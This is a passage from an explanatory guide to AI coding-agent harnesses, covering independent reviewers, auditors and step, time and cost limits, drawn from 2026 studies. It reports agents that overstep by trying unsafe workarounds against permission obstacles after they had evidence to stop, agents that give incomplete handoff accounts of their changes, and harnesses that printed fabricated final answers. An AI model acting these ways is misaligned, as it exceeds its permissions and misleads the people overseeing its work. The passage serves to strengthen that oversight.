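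Mia's reviewer should therefore start with her request, the acceptance conditions and the working shop, and form its own view before it reads the agent's account. In *VeriHarness* (2026), merging two checking investigations into one context cost less but lowered the score on every benchmark. It is less clear whether a reviewer should get the full log, because the log contains both the unused evidence that Wang and colleagues found and the reasoning that led to the agent's mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the log gave no consistent benefit and raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%. One compromise would be to give the reviewer the tool results without the agent's explanations.

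Grading every step is harder than checking the result. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared how 20 models and human experts graded 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs. The models leaned toward calling steps correct and had trouble telling harmless exploration from mistakes. A reviewer that stops an agent for opening an irrelevant file would interrupt harmless work, so reviews work better at the end of each part of the job.

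*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines contracts and fresh reviews in one system. A manager writes a contract for one part of the job, and an agent with a fresh context carries it out. An auditor with read-only access to the environment then checks the result, and only what it confirms goes into the record for the next part. With the model Qwen 3.7-Plus, the system raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 69.7% to 77.2% and used 24% fewer tokens than Claude Code alone.

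That experiment tested all the practices together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The savings also didn't extend to a benchmark that mixes desktop and command-line work, where the system used 2.3 times as many tokens but solved far more tasks. All three roles normally used the same model. If the manager misread the user's request, the auditor might confirm that the agent had met the wrong contract.

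### Limits on steps, time and cost

On one of Ma and colleagues' tasks, an agent without the new harness kept returning for more than 400 steps to a dialog box that had stopped responding, even though it had recognized the problem. A step limit would have ended this loop. A time limit is better for a command that hangs, because the agent may wait for hours within a single step. A spending limit covers runs with expensive steps, such as when the harness resends a long history every time.

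*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop by themselves when they can't continue. The researchers took repair tasks that agents could normally attempt and added obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as a source folder the agent didn't have permission to change. On average, eight models had enough evidence of the obstacle by step 7.5 but made another 38.9 tool calls. In 34.0% of these runs, the agent continued to the 80-step limit. Some agents tried unsafe workarounds, and every workaround the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

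The agents could already end a run by reporting that they could not verify their work. When the researchers added a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions for using it, only 6.7% of runs reached the limit. The average number of further calls fell to 17.5, and the share of runs with an unsafe attempt after the evidence was available fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

The tool also led agents to hand over the task too soon in ten runs, where the fault was temporary and another try would have worked. Some models rarely used the tool. For one of them, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the researchers added a rule to the harness that detected a pattern of failed attempts and reminded the agent to review what it could still do. With this rule, the agent handed over 42.5% of blocked runs on a separate set of tasks, up from 16.3% without it.

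Fixed limits can cut off good runs. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 98.5% of runs without a lasting obstacle finished within the 80-step limit. But in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), runs averaged 239 turns and 89 minutes, and agents often ran out of time after making real progress. A team should base its limits on how long successful runs of similar work take. It should also leave time for repairs. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the critic confirmed a defect, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent fixed it.

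Agents also keep working after they have finished a task. In Yang and colleagues' main test, Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands after its tests first passed, but in at least 80% of these runs it submitted the code it already had. Ending the run once the same code had passed twice cut the cost by 23%. The share of solved tasks fell by about one percentage point, though the researchers couldn't rule out a drop of more than two points. This rule doesn't catch mistakes that the tests miss, such as Mia's five-cent discount.

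When a run reaches a limit, the harness should report it as unfinished. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 long runs and found that 26 had crashed when a model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

A useful handoff also describes the state of the work. In Chen and colleagues' study, almost all the agents' handoff reports named the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% didn't fully describe what the agent had already changed or tested. A person who takes over with an incomplete report may repeat finished work or build on code that nobody has checked.
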